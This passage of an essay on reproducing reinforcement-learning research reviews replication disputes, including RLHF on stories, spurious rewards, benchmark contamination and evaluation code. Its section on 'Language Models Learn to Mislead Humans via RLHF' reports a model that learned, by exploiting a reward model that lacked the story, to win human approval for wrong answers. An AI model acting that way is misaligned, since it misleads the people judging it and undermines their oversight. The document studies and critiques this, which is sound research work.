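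Episodes in these tasks have a fixed maximum length, but the usual value network isn't given the time left. The findings also led Tucker and colleagues to improve this network. They had it predict an average reward per step, multiplied that by the discounted number of steps remaining, and added a second prediction for the particular state. If the average reward is 2 and the discount factor is 0.99, that product is about 200 with 1,000 steps left but only 19 with ten steps left. TRPO with this change outperformed both ordinary TRPO and TRPO with an action-dependent baseline on the tasks they tried, with five seeds each.

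The re-examination of Q-Prop limits its conclusion to robot-control tasks. The team suggests that action-dependent baselines may still help where a single action can decide the whole episode, such as a step off a cliff. Four of Q-Prop's five authors were on this team. The team stressed that it couldn't have done the work without the code earlier researchers had released.

### Did human feedback teach a model to mislead people?

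Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model with a reward model fitted to people's judgements. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked whether RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it more correct.

In one task, a model answered questions about stories averaging about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Wen and colleagues used PPO to train Llama 2, an open language model with seven billion parameters. They used two reward models, a general one fitted to people's preferences between chatbot answers and a task-specific one fitted to judgements of arguments about stories. In the other task, a model wrote short programs and got a reward if they passed the two easiest tests.

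Wen and colleagues then hired people to judge 250 outputs from before the training and 250 from after it. The judges did not know which outputs were which. They had three minutes for each answer about a story, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes for each program.

| Setting | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
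| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the correctness of the model's outputs. Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so a few gullible judges can't explain the result. Earlier studies had deliberately built misleading models. Wen and colleagues presented their result as more worrying because the behaviour had emerged from "standard, innocuous practices".

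Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenged that description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had first wanted to build on the original paper. They reran the released code for the stories with the general reward model and got roughly the published curve, in which the reward model's score rose and accuracy fell slightly.

But in each run, their trained model chose the same option about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Before any RL, the released starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time. This looked suspicious, so they read the code carefully.

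The program cut every story after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, although Llama 2 can read 4,096. GPT-4o, a stronger language model, rated about 86% to 88% of the cut stories as lacking enough information to settle the questions. A policy that can answer 13% of the questions from the text and guesses the rest can be right at most about 57% of the time (0.13 + 0.87 × 0.5), unless the wording of a question gives the answer away. Accuracy therefore had little room to rise, however good the reward was.

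The reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story, so it couldn't check arguments against the text and could only reward those that sounded right. Since the policy usually had no way to determine the correct answer either, training could improve little except persuasiveness.

A careful reader could easily have missed this in the paper. An appendix table lists the inputs of both reward models, and the story isn't among them. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy saw part of it, so a reader would naturally assume that the table was abbreviated.

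Wen and colleagues had also checked their RLHF program by training models with the true reward, which depends only on whether the answer is correct. Correctness improved, and they took this as a sign that the program worked. This was a reasonable test of the PPO code, but it replaced the reward model, so it couldn't reveal that the reward model was missing the story.

### Testing the critics' explanation

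Chandna and colleagues then reran the story experiment, this time giving the whole story to both the policy and the reward model. To fit it in, they switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which accepts up to 128,000 tokens. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and had the policy reason before answering, whereas the original prompt asked for the answer first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

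The claim failed to replicate under a corrected setup. But several things had changed at once, so a further test restored the missing-information flaws while keeping the new model and prompts.

| | Cut story for the policy, no story for the reward model | Full story for both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, answer first | reward rose, accuracy fell slightly | not run |
| Llama 3.1, reasoning first | accuracy stayed close to chance, without the harmful pattern | accuracy rose to 72% |

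Chandna and colleagues use "the harmful pattern" to mean that reward goes up while accuracy goes down. The pattern was still absent when they restored the flaws, so the flaws alone don't explain it, and the original model or prompts must have contributed. They acknowledge that they didn't separate the effects of those two. Yet elsewhere they attribute the pattern entirely to the missing information, which is more than their experiment supports. Comparing the two Llama 3.1 runs does show that access to the story has a large effect on accuracy.

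Filling the empty cell in the table would be informative, but the average story is too long for Llama 2. One could instead test Llama 2 on only the shorter stories, or on as much of each story as fits in its context window. It would also be useful to run Llama 3.1 with the original prompts and the cut stories, to see whether the model or the prompts made the pattern disappear.

The critics also didn't repeat the human study. This matters because Wen and colleagues' main claim was that people's approval rises much more than correctness does, which can happen without accuracy falling. A model whose accuracy stays near 50% could still become better at convincing people. The model that reached 72% is still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has measured how often people would accept its wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model probably has to exploit its reward model before it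 can mislead people, and Wen and colleagues' reasoning supports this. The new accuracy figures are therefore relevant, but they can't replace the missing human judgements.

Limited computing power explains some of these gaps. Each run with full stories needed eight A100 GPUs for about three days, or nearly 580 GPU hours. The team could do only one run at a time and often waited days for the machines.

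The critics did no new training on the task-specific reward model or the programming task. The task-specific reward model also didn't receive the story, so the same objection applies to its results. The programming result is more credible. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

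### The original authors' reply

An earlier version of the critique included a reply from the original authors. They said the reward model's weaknesses were part of the design. Real judges have limited time and can't check every answer against a long text, and withholding the story was meant to imitate that. They hadn't told the model to deceive anyone, trained it on deceptive examples, or rewarded deception directly. In their view, a reward that a model can exploit doesn't make the resulting behaviour intentional, since every reward model fitted to human preferences has flaws. They added that cutting long inputs is common in popular RL software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

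Some of this is convincing. The people in the study had the story, and the model still misled them more often after training, even though it hadn't been trained against them. Its persuasiveness therefore carried over from a judge without the story to judges who had it. Researchers also often build a simplified case of a failure to study it, and the experiment is useful in that way.

The defence of the setup as realistic is weaker. A person reading 250 words a minute can read 750 words in three minutes, about a fifth of an average story, and can look for the relevant passage. The reward model was given none of the story. The original authors pointed to earlier experiments in which the judges couldn't read the whole text either, but according to Chandna and colleagues, those judges had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations. If the cuts were deliberate, the paper should have mentioned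 them, because readers needed that information to judge how standard the practices were.

The rerun supports the published curve, and the corrected experiment weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this behaviour on the story task. Neither provides much evidence about the broader idea that training for human approval can reward persuasive mistakes. Even the critics consider that idea correct in theory and a plausible risk for future models. Researchers on a small project should decide which of these claims to test before starting, because each needs a different experiment.

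### What one researcher found in 255 papers

Detailed disputes like these are rare, so they can't show how often published results hold up. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) has probably the best-known data. Between 2012 and 2017, Raff tried to implement 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the original code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his program confirmed at least 75% of its claims, with some flexibility about exact numbers. He succeeded with 162, or 63.5%.

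These papers came from all over machine learning, and many covered simpler methods than deep RL, so the rate for reward learning could well be lower.

Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which ones went with success:

- Readability had the strongest relationship. Raff measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a complete implementation. He reproduced every paper that he had to read only once.
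- Papers that gave their settings (hyperparameters) were more likely to work, as were papers with more tables per page.
- Papers with more equations per page were less likely to work. The most readable papers had 2.25 equations per page, and the others had between 3.6 and 3.9.
- He never reproduced a paper that needed a computer cluster, although he had access to one.
- Neither the year of publication nor whether the authors had released their code made a significant difference.

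The readability result is partly circular, because a paper that is hard to reproduce for some other reason, such as a missing step, also gets reread more often. Raff deliberately didn't use released code, so in looking at code release he tested only whether authors who release code also write clearer papers.

Raff emailed authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors didn't. Replies may have supplied missing details or encouraged him to keep trying. Authors who know that their result is weak may also be less likely to answer. Raff rarely suspected that a result was false. He mostly blamed unclear notation, missing steps and missing settings, although he was relying on memory because he hadn't recorded the reasons at the time.

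Raff's success rate also depended on how long he kept trying. One paper took him four and a half years of on-and-off work. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) examines the 90 successful attempts for which the time was known. The median was 53.5 days, and many took months or years. If he had given up on every paper after 53.5 days, he would have counted half of those successes as failures.

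The 63.5% is therefore not an estimate of how many papers are correct. Suppose that reimplementing a false claim appears to succeed 5% of the time. If 80% of the papers were correct and Raff confirmed 78% of those, he would get about 63.5%. He would get the same figure if only 65% were correct and he confirmed 95% of those, and his data can't distinguish the two cases.

### How much should a failure lower your confidence?

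Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a way to think about this. Suppose that before the attempt you are 80% confident in a claim. Suppose also that if the claim is false, an attempt will still appear to succeed 5% of the time, perhaps because of a lucky seed. A short attempt finds a real effect half the time, as a two-month limit would have done for Raff's 90 timed successes. If the attempt fails, then

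P(claim is true, given the failure) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.68

A long and careful attempt might find a real effect 90% of the time. After a failure of that kind, the probability is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.30

| Attempt | Finds a real effect | Confidence after failure | Confidence after success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 50% | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Long | 90% | 0.30 | 0.99 |

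These inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact values. After a short failed attempt, the claim is still more likely true than false, but a long failed attempt is probably reason to doubt it. A success is strong evidence for the claim regardless of the attempt's length, provided false successes are rare.

The chance that a reimplementation will find a real effect depends on the person, the budget and the method, and is easy to overestimate. If Rahtz had given up before he found his two normalisation mistakes, he would have reported a failure caused by those mistakes rather than by DRLHP. A programmer whose code has already reproduced an easier published result has more reason to trust a failure on a harder one.

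The 5% figure for false successes isn't fixed either. A rerun of the original code may reproduce a false claim almost every time, because it repeats the fault that caused it. If a rerun succeeds 95% of the time when the claim is true and 90% when it is false, a success raises your confidence only from 0.80 to 0.81. The rerun of the RLHF code was close to this case. It confirmed that the curve was genuine but gave very little evidence about whether standard RLHF would produce it. Writing new code from the text lowers the false-success rate, but not always to 5%, because on a task like Hopper even a useless reward can raise the score.

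Several failures are stronger evidence than one, but usually weaker than the formula suggests. Two short failures would reduce the 80% to 53% if they were independent. But if the paper omits an important setting, everyone who works from the text will fail for the same reason, so ten failures may be little more informative than one. In that case, emailing the authors is better than trying again.

### Which attempts get published

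The calculation assumes that you know about all the attempts. In practice, you know only about the published ones, and people seldom publish failures. Suppose 100 people try to rebuild a method, and 60 succeed. If half of those who succeed write about it but only one in ten of the others do, readers will see 30 successes and four failures, an apparent success rate of 88% instead of 60%.

People who fail to reproduce a result often have good reasons not to publish. They can't rule out a bug in their own code, and a report that an agent didn't learn is dull to write and hard to defend. Both re-examinations described above were publishable because the researchers could explain what had gone wrong. Someone who gets a low score and never finds the cause usually has nothing to submit, though this is probably the most common kind of failure. A lack of published failures is therefore weak evidence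 that a method is easy to reproduce.

Which papers people choose to reproduce also matters, because popular papers get several attempts while most get none. Only 173 of the 1,427 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019, another large machine-learning conference, entered its reproducibility challenge, according to *Position*. There's no reason to think this 12% was typical. *ReproducedPapers.org* (Yildiz and colleagues, 2020) describes a website where students publish their reproductions, which at the time had 57 reproductions covering only 24 papers.

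Famous papers are probably easier than average to reproduce, since other people have already explained them and found the missing details. Raff's sample has this bias, because many of his attempts were at well-known algorithms for a software library he was writing, and he could use lecture notes. Suspicious papers are probably harder to reproduce, so if researchers mostly re-examine results that look too good, the share that fail will be higher than for papers in general. These biases push in opposite directions, but nobody knows how large they are, so we can't assume they cancel out.

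Raff's study has another bias because he dropped any paper whose original code he looked at before reproducing it. This kept the attempts independent, but people tend to look at the code when they are stuck, so the rule probably removed more failures than successes. He doesn't report how many papers he dropped. If the rule removed 30 papers that he would otherwise have failed to reproduce, counting them as failures would lower his success rate from 63.5% to 57%.

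Some journals and researchers want to make such work easier to publish. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* has introduced reproducibility reports to encourage independent attempts to reproduce its papers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose that machine-learning conferences open a "Refutations and Critiques" track, because the conferences have no robust way to correct flawed papers after accepting them. Such a track would suit critiques that explain what went wrong, but it would be less useful for reimplementations that failed for unknown reasons.

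## Does reinforcement learning on language models have the same problems?

An Atari agent starts out pressing buttons at random, but a language model can already solve some maths problems before RL begins. This removes much of the difficulty of exploration, but it also makes a higher score harder to interpret. The model may have learned to reason better, to put its answer where the scoring program looks for it, or to recall test questions that appeared in its original training data.

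### Short training and short tests

RLHF still depends on a reward model, which can lack vital information, as in the dispute over whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people. For maths, researchers usually replace the reward model with a program that gives 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. They call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Nobody has to fit this reward, so it doesn't change as the policy changes.

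Much of this work uses GRPO, a relative of PPO that needs no value network:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question.
2. The checking program gives each answer a reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. It updates the model with PPO's clipped formula, applied to every token of every answer.

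If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

A run may last only a few hundred updates, and the tests are often tiny. AIME'24, taken from a 2024 American maths competition, has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. A question is worth 2.5 points on AMC'23, which has 40 questions, and 0.2 points on MATH-500, which has 500.

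### Which gains survived a second test

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-tested published models in one common setup. They first measured how much a model's score changes between test runs that differ only in the seed. Across 20 such runs per model, scores on AIME'24 varied by up to 15 points.

Their results for R1-Distill 1.5B, a small model that many projects train further, show that a single test run can be misleading. The model's AIME'24 score has a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 6.8 points, or about two questions. If each score is the average of ten runs, that falls to about 2.1 points. Some of the papers under review used 64 runs, and others used one.

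The settings for generating text also affect scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly words are chosen, moved scores by up to 15 points. Changing top_p, which excludes unlikely words, moved them by up to 8. A low limit on answer length also lowers scores, because the model runs out of space before it finishes.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computer clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME'24. Some of that variation is probably due to chance. If each cluster's score averages ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of five clusters will differ by about 4 points on average even if the hardware has no effect.

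They then compared each RL-trained model with the model it started from, averaging ten test runs on AIME and three on MATH-500. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill 1.5B, before further RL | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before RL | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
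| Oat-Zero 7B | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |

The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, which is three to five questions on AIME'24. In the new test, none of the three Open-RS models was significantly better than R1-Distill. DeepScaleR was the only model trained from R1-Distill 1.5B with robust gains across the tests. STILL-3 was judged to have no significant improvement. That may be too strict, since its lead on AIME'24 is about 2.6 times the standard error of that lead, but the lead shrinks to 1.7 points on AIME'25.

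RL helped more when it started from a model without instruction tuning. Oat-Zero gained 15 points on MATH-500, though it still scored below Qwen's own tuned version. Hochlehnert and colleagues report that Open Reasoner Zero was the only RL-trained model to beat the tuned version on every test, but their table shows it scoring lower on Minerva, 31.6 against 34.9.

They also measured how often a model solves a question in at least one of several attempts. On AIME'24, DeepScaleR led its starting model by 9 points with one attempt per question but only 0.6 with five. This suggests that RL mostly made the model more reliable on questions it could already sometimes solve. On AIME'25, the lead shrank less, from 4.4 points with one attempt to 3.6 with five.

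These seeds repeat only the test, so the study shows whether a released model is better than its starting point, but not whether training with the same method again would produce a good model.

### Starting scores that were too low

A gain from training is the difference between a model's scores before and after it, so an error in either score distorts the gain equally. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at seven popular papers on RL for language models. Some claimed that a model could improve its reasoning by training on a single example, or with its own confidence as the reward. Most of the seven reported a score for the untrained model well below the one in Qwen's official releases or in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested properly.

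Chandak and colleagues attribute much of the apparent gain to the test setup. Before RL, a model may be able to solve a problem but still be marked wrong because it writes the answer in the wrong format, hits a length limit or is sampled at an unsuitable temperature. RL can teach the model to fit the test, but a better prompt or answer parser would do the same without training.

But their method has a weakness. They compared published numbers from different setups and didn't retest the trained models. If a better setup also raised the trained model's score by 15 points, the gain would be as large as before. They also acknowledge that some official scores came from prompts with worked examples, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Prabhu also co-wrote the Sober Look study, so the two criticisms aren't fully independent. I think the criticisms show that the evidence for those methods was insufficient,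 but not that the methods don't work.

### Random rewards that raised the score

One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and replaced the correct reward with worse and worse substitutes.

| The answer gets a reward of 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
| --- | --- |
| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
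| it matches a common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. On Llama and OLMo, two other families of open models, the useless rewards almost never helped and sometimes did harm. Shao and colleagues suggested that RL was bringing out something Qwen had already learned, and warned against testing new methods on Qwen alone. When they tried two published methods on other families, one using a single training example and the other using majority votes, the gains often disappeared too.

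Chandak and colleagues objected that the starting score of 49.4 should have been about 64. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team's reply, reported that the results held with several prompts. But the team had also found that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | Score |
| --- | --- |
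| no training, Qwen's default prompt | 49.4 |
| no training, Hochlehnert and colleagues' setup | 64.3 |
| no training, answer forced to begin with a promise to use Python | 64.4 |
| no training, placeholder text as the prompt | about 69 |
| random rewards | about 71 |
| correct rewards | about 78 |

The second row comes from a different test setup, so small differences between rows mean little. But a nonsense prompt raised the model's score nearly as much as 300 steps of training on random rewards. The reply defends the experiment but also supports the critics' main point. A fair measure of a method is the trained model's score with its best prompt, minus the untrained model's score with its best prompt.

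### Why a coin toss can train anything

Shao and colleagues looked for the hidden ability that the training had brought out. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and made up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

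If each style's accuracy stayed the same, that switch would raise the overall score to 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0, or about 59.5. This would account for roughly half of the 21-point gain. Another test suggests that code is only part of the explanation. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, rewarding correct format stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers still gave its full gain on MATH-500.

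Random rewards push the model in a particular direction, even though the updates ought to cancel out on average, since an answer's advantage is as likely to be positive as negative. Shao and colleagues traced the imbalance to clipping. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this effect with two tokens and a clipping limit of 0.2.

Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20% since the model wrote the batch, clipping removes the gradient from positive advantages, but negative ones still push the probability down. If the advantages are random, the average push is therefore downward. When the probability has fallen by more than 20%, clipping removes the gradient from negative advantages instead, so the average push is upward. A token that started at 0.5 can cross either limit, 0.6 or 0.4, so the two effects roughly balance. A token that started at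 0.85 can fall below 0.68 but can't rise above 1.02, because no probability exceeds 1. Only the upward push applies to it, so tokens that were already likely tend to become more likely.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement over 650 steps, although some seeds improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in one of the simplest RL problems, a choice between two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, behaved as expected.

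Later work disputes how much this matters. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, describes a study that found the clipping bias too small to provide a signal and saw gains from random rewards on models other than Qwen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing the model's entropy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaces the questions with random tokens. OLMo-2's response to random rewards depended heavily on whether a normal maths instruction came with the tokens, and Qwen and Llama showed the same pattern. So the prompt alone can bring out useful behaviour for random updates to strengthen.

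### Test questions the model had already read

Wu and colleagues proposed another explanation, that Qwen had memorised the test. They gave models the first part of each question and asked them to continue. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed a MATH-500 question word for word and then solved it.

| Given the first 60% of each question | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
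| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500: completes the question exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: gives the right answer | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| AIME'24: completes the question exactly | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME'25: completes the question exactly | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025: completes the question exactly | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests came out after Qwen2.5, so its training data couldn't have included them. The sharp drop on those tests is strong evidence that the training data did include the older questions, probably with their solutions. Shao and colleagues' results fit this. On AIME'24, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points, or about three questions. On AIME'25, the substitute rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

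Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems with five or ten steps to test the effect of rewards on questions the model had not memorised. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards. Training was unstable and brought no reliable gain with random rewards, and performance collapsed with reversed rewards. The researchers concluded that contamination, not Qwen's mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500.

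Contamination is clearly present, but this experiment doesn't quite prove that it causes the gains. The new problems also differed from MATH-500 in other ways. They were long calculations with awkward decimals, and the reward gave partial credit for near misses (an answer 0.5 away from 6,490.42 earns 0.75). If random rewards strengthen whatever the model is already confident about, they would also fail on a new kind of problem where it has no confident habit to strengthen. Wu and colleagues' own two-token example implies this. New competition problems in the style of MATH-500 would be a better test. AIME'25 comes close, but its 30 questions are too few to measure a small gain.

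The evidence for memorisation has grown since. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, presented at ICML, traces a circuit inside Qwen2.5 that retrieves memorised solutions after training on useless rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* defends its experiments by arguing that its training data didn't overlap with Qwen's, but Wu and colleagues' objection concerns the test questions. *Checking the Checkers* considers the cause an open question, and I agree, because the explanations are compatible. The same training run could teach the model the answer format, make it use more code and make it more confident in answers it remembers.

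Shao and colleagues have also moved closer to their critics' position. In February 2026 they revised their abstract to add that such gains don't reflect genuine improvements in capability. The ICML version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends a run with useless rewards as a routine control, which follows the same logic as fixing GAIL's classifier at 0.5.

### Two programs that disagree about the same model

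Atari code usually has one network that both plays and learns. RL on language models often uses one program, such as vLLM, to generate the answers and another to compute the updates, because generating millions of tokens quickly and computing gradients are different engineering problems. Both programs load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and may round them differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

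The generation engine samples the answers from its own version of the policy, but GRPO's formula assumes they came from the version whose probabilities the training program computes. Suppose the engine gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the training program gives it 0.12. The token then appears less often in the data than the formula assumes, so each appearance should count 1.2 times. Without a correction, each appearance counts once, and the update differs from the one GRPO specifies.

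The fault is easy to miss because many programs compute both the new and the old probability on the training side. PPO's ratio then starts at exactly 1, however much the engine's probabilities differ. If the program takes the old probability from the engine instead, the ratio in this example starts at 1.2, which is already at the clipping limit.

A common repair multiplies each token's contribution by the training program's probability divided by the engine's, with a cap to stop a few tokens from dominating. This is only approximate, because an exact correction for a whole answer would multiply the ratios of all its tokens, and small differences compound. If each token's ratio typically differs from 1 by 1% in a random direction, the product over 10,000 tokens typically differs from 1 by a factor of about 2.7.

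The two programs can even split the same text into different tokens. If the engine generated "re" and "start" but passed on only the text, the training program might encode "restart" as a single token and train on a choice the model never made. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) mentions a publicly reported tokenisation divergence in verl, a popular training library, that several users reproduced independently.

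Gou and Lu placed their faults at this kind of boundary, and their remedy suits it well. A project can save the tokens and probabilities from both sides for one batch, before any update, and compare them without an extra training run.

### Fifty repositories, 37 ways to disagree

Two teams may report different scores from identical model outputs if their code handles failures differently. Masters and colleagues audited how 50 popular code repositories for training and testing language models and agents handle failures such as crashes, timeouts and answers the scoring program can't read. None of the 50 reports the number of failed or skipped attempts next to the main score. Most drop the failures without a visible count, and others turn them into ordinary scores.

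Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 60, fails 25 and crashes on 15. Its success rate is 60% if crashes count as failures and 71% if the program drops them. Both numbers are defensible, but a reader who sees only one can't compare it with another project's success rate.

The audit also lists 37 discrepancies between codebases in success rates, costs or timing. In one, LLaMA-65B scores 63.7 on a general knowledge test with one evaluation program and 48.8 with another, because the programs use different prompts and extract answers differently. In a separate experiment, Masters and colleagues changed only the scoring rule applied to saved outputs. This moved scores by up to 20.9 points and reversed the order of two leading models on one test.

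Not all 37 are equally convincing. One compares the cost of running a model on different benchmarks, which you'd expect to differ. Many are about testing agents, not RL. But some affect training directly. For example, if the reward function crashes, the Verifiers library records a reward of zero, while the TRL library marks the reward as missing.

With GRPO, an error in one reward changes the advantages of the whole group. For example, a group might have four answers, of which two are right, one is wrong, and one is right but crashes the checker. If the program records the crash as a reward of zero, the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the model learns to avoid a correct answer. If the program leaves that answer out, the other three get 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Both programs can run without reporting an error, but they would train different models from the same data.

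Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish the full record of each attempt, the scoring rule, and a list of what the rule left out. Other people could then recompute a score without generating the answers again.

### What has changed for a project with few GPUs

Checking someone else's finished model has become much easier because many language-model teams release their weights, whereas nobody can re-test an Atari agent from a learning curve. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran their standardised tests on rented machines with a single A100 each and published the software setup. Ten runs of AIME'24 need only 300 answers, so a small project can test whether a released model beats its starting model without doing any training.

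Checking the training method still takes a lot of compute. A convincing experiment on Qwen needs one run with the real reward and one with a random reward, then both again on a second model family. That makes four runs, or 12 with three seeds each, before any debugging. Agarwal and colleagues' warnings about small samples in Atari experiments apply here too.

Using a smaller model saves money but can make a random-reward control misleading. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began to improve only after about 100 steps, while the 7B model improved within the first 50. Someone who stopped the small model's control run at 50 steps would see no gain and wrongly conclude that the improvement in the main run came from the real reward.

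Checking for memorisation takes less compute, because Wu and colleagues' test with truncated questions needs no training. A project can run it on whatever model and benchmark it plans to use. That matters because benchmarks can end up in the training data of later models. AIME'25 was new to Qwen2.5, but a model trained in 2026 may well have been trained on it, and Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3, the next generation.

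## What makes reproduction cheaper, and can AI agents do it?

Small projects spend much of their effort on work that somebody has already done, such as finding PPO's unwritten details or measuring how much scores vary between seeds. Maintained libraries, shared training logs and conference rules help projects reuse some of that work. AI agents, meaning language models that write code and run commands on their own, could instead make the work easier to repeat.

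### Libraries and shared logs

Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL both provide PPO, DQN and similar algorithms. Stable-Baselines3 is a package that your program imports. Automated tests cover most of its code, and a companion project publishes tuned settings for many tasks. CleanRL puts each version of an algorithm in a single file. Its PPO for Atari takes a few hundred lines, so you can read everything the program does from top to bottom. But when several files share a bug, the developers have to fix it in each one.

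A project that needs PPO only as a component, as DRLHP does, will probably save more time with Stable-Baselines3. CleanRL is better for changing PPO itself or checking a detail against a paper. The choice of library clearly matters, since Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL did far better than RLlib and Tianshou when Hundal and colleagues used the same settings for all of them. Even the better libraries gave different results on several games, though, and nobody seems to have measured how many hours a library saves.

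Using a library also doesn't prevent bugs in the code you write around it. Rahtz built on OpenAI's published RL code, and his normalisation bugs were in other parts of the program. Neither Stable-Baselines3 nor CleanRL includes DRLHP, so anyone working on reward learning has to write that part themselves or rely on the imitation library, which may not be maintained.

Open RL Benchmark is a public collection of training logs. By early 2024 it held more than 25,000 runs, which had taken over eight years of computing time. At the 50 cents an hour that Rahtz paid, those runs would cost about $35,000. The logs include settings, software versions and internal measurements as well as returns, so you can check whether your PPO implementation learns at the usual speed without running other implementations yourself.

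The logs can also show how much an algorithm's scores vary between seeds, which can save you from paying for pilot runs. But they mostly cover standard algorithms on standard tasks, so they offer little help with DRLHP. A log from a faulty program looks much like any other, and comparing your results with a log is misleading if your version of the environment differs from the one it was recorded on.

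### What conferences ask of authors

In 2019, NeurIPS encouraged authors to submit code, required a checklist about their methods and experiments, and invited other people to reproduce accepted papers. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to nearly three quarters in 2019. The organisers had no comparison group, and sharing code was already becoming more common, so these measures may not have caused all of the increase.

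Sharing code seems to help. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) describes an attempt to replicate 30 highly cited studies, eight of which needed data or hardware that the team couldn't get. Of the rest, the team at least partly reproduced six of the seven (86%) that shared code and data, but only five of the 15 (33%) that shared just data. These samples are small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Authors who share code may also be more careful in general. Raff's study doesn't show whether sharing code helps, because he avoided using released code.

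A checklist can record that code exists without anyone checking what the code does. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) used an AI system to compare the text and code of 100 randomly chosen papers. The system retrieved code for 87 of them, but found the code behind every result it traced for only eight. It also reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper with code. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these and judged 10% wrong or trivial. The findings therefore look fairly reliable, although this check can't measure how many problems the system missed.

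Such an audit would be useful before publication, while the authors still remember what they did. It can't replace retraining the system, because the code may match the text and still produce a result that depends on a lucky seed.

### An order of work for a small project

No experiment has compared ways of organising a reproduction. The steps below put quick checks before slow ones, and each guards against a failure that has already wasted someone's time.

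1. Choose a paper with few interacting parts. If each part of a program has a 10% chance of containing an unnoticed fault, three parts are all sound 73% of the time, and ten parts only 35% of the time.
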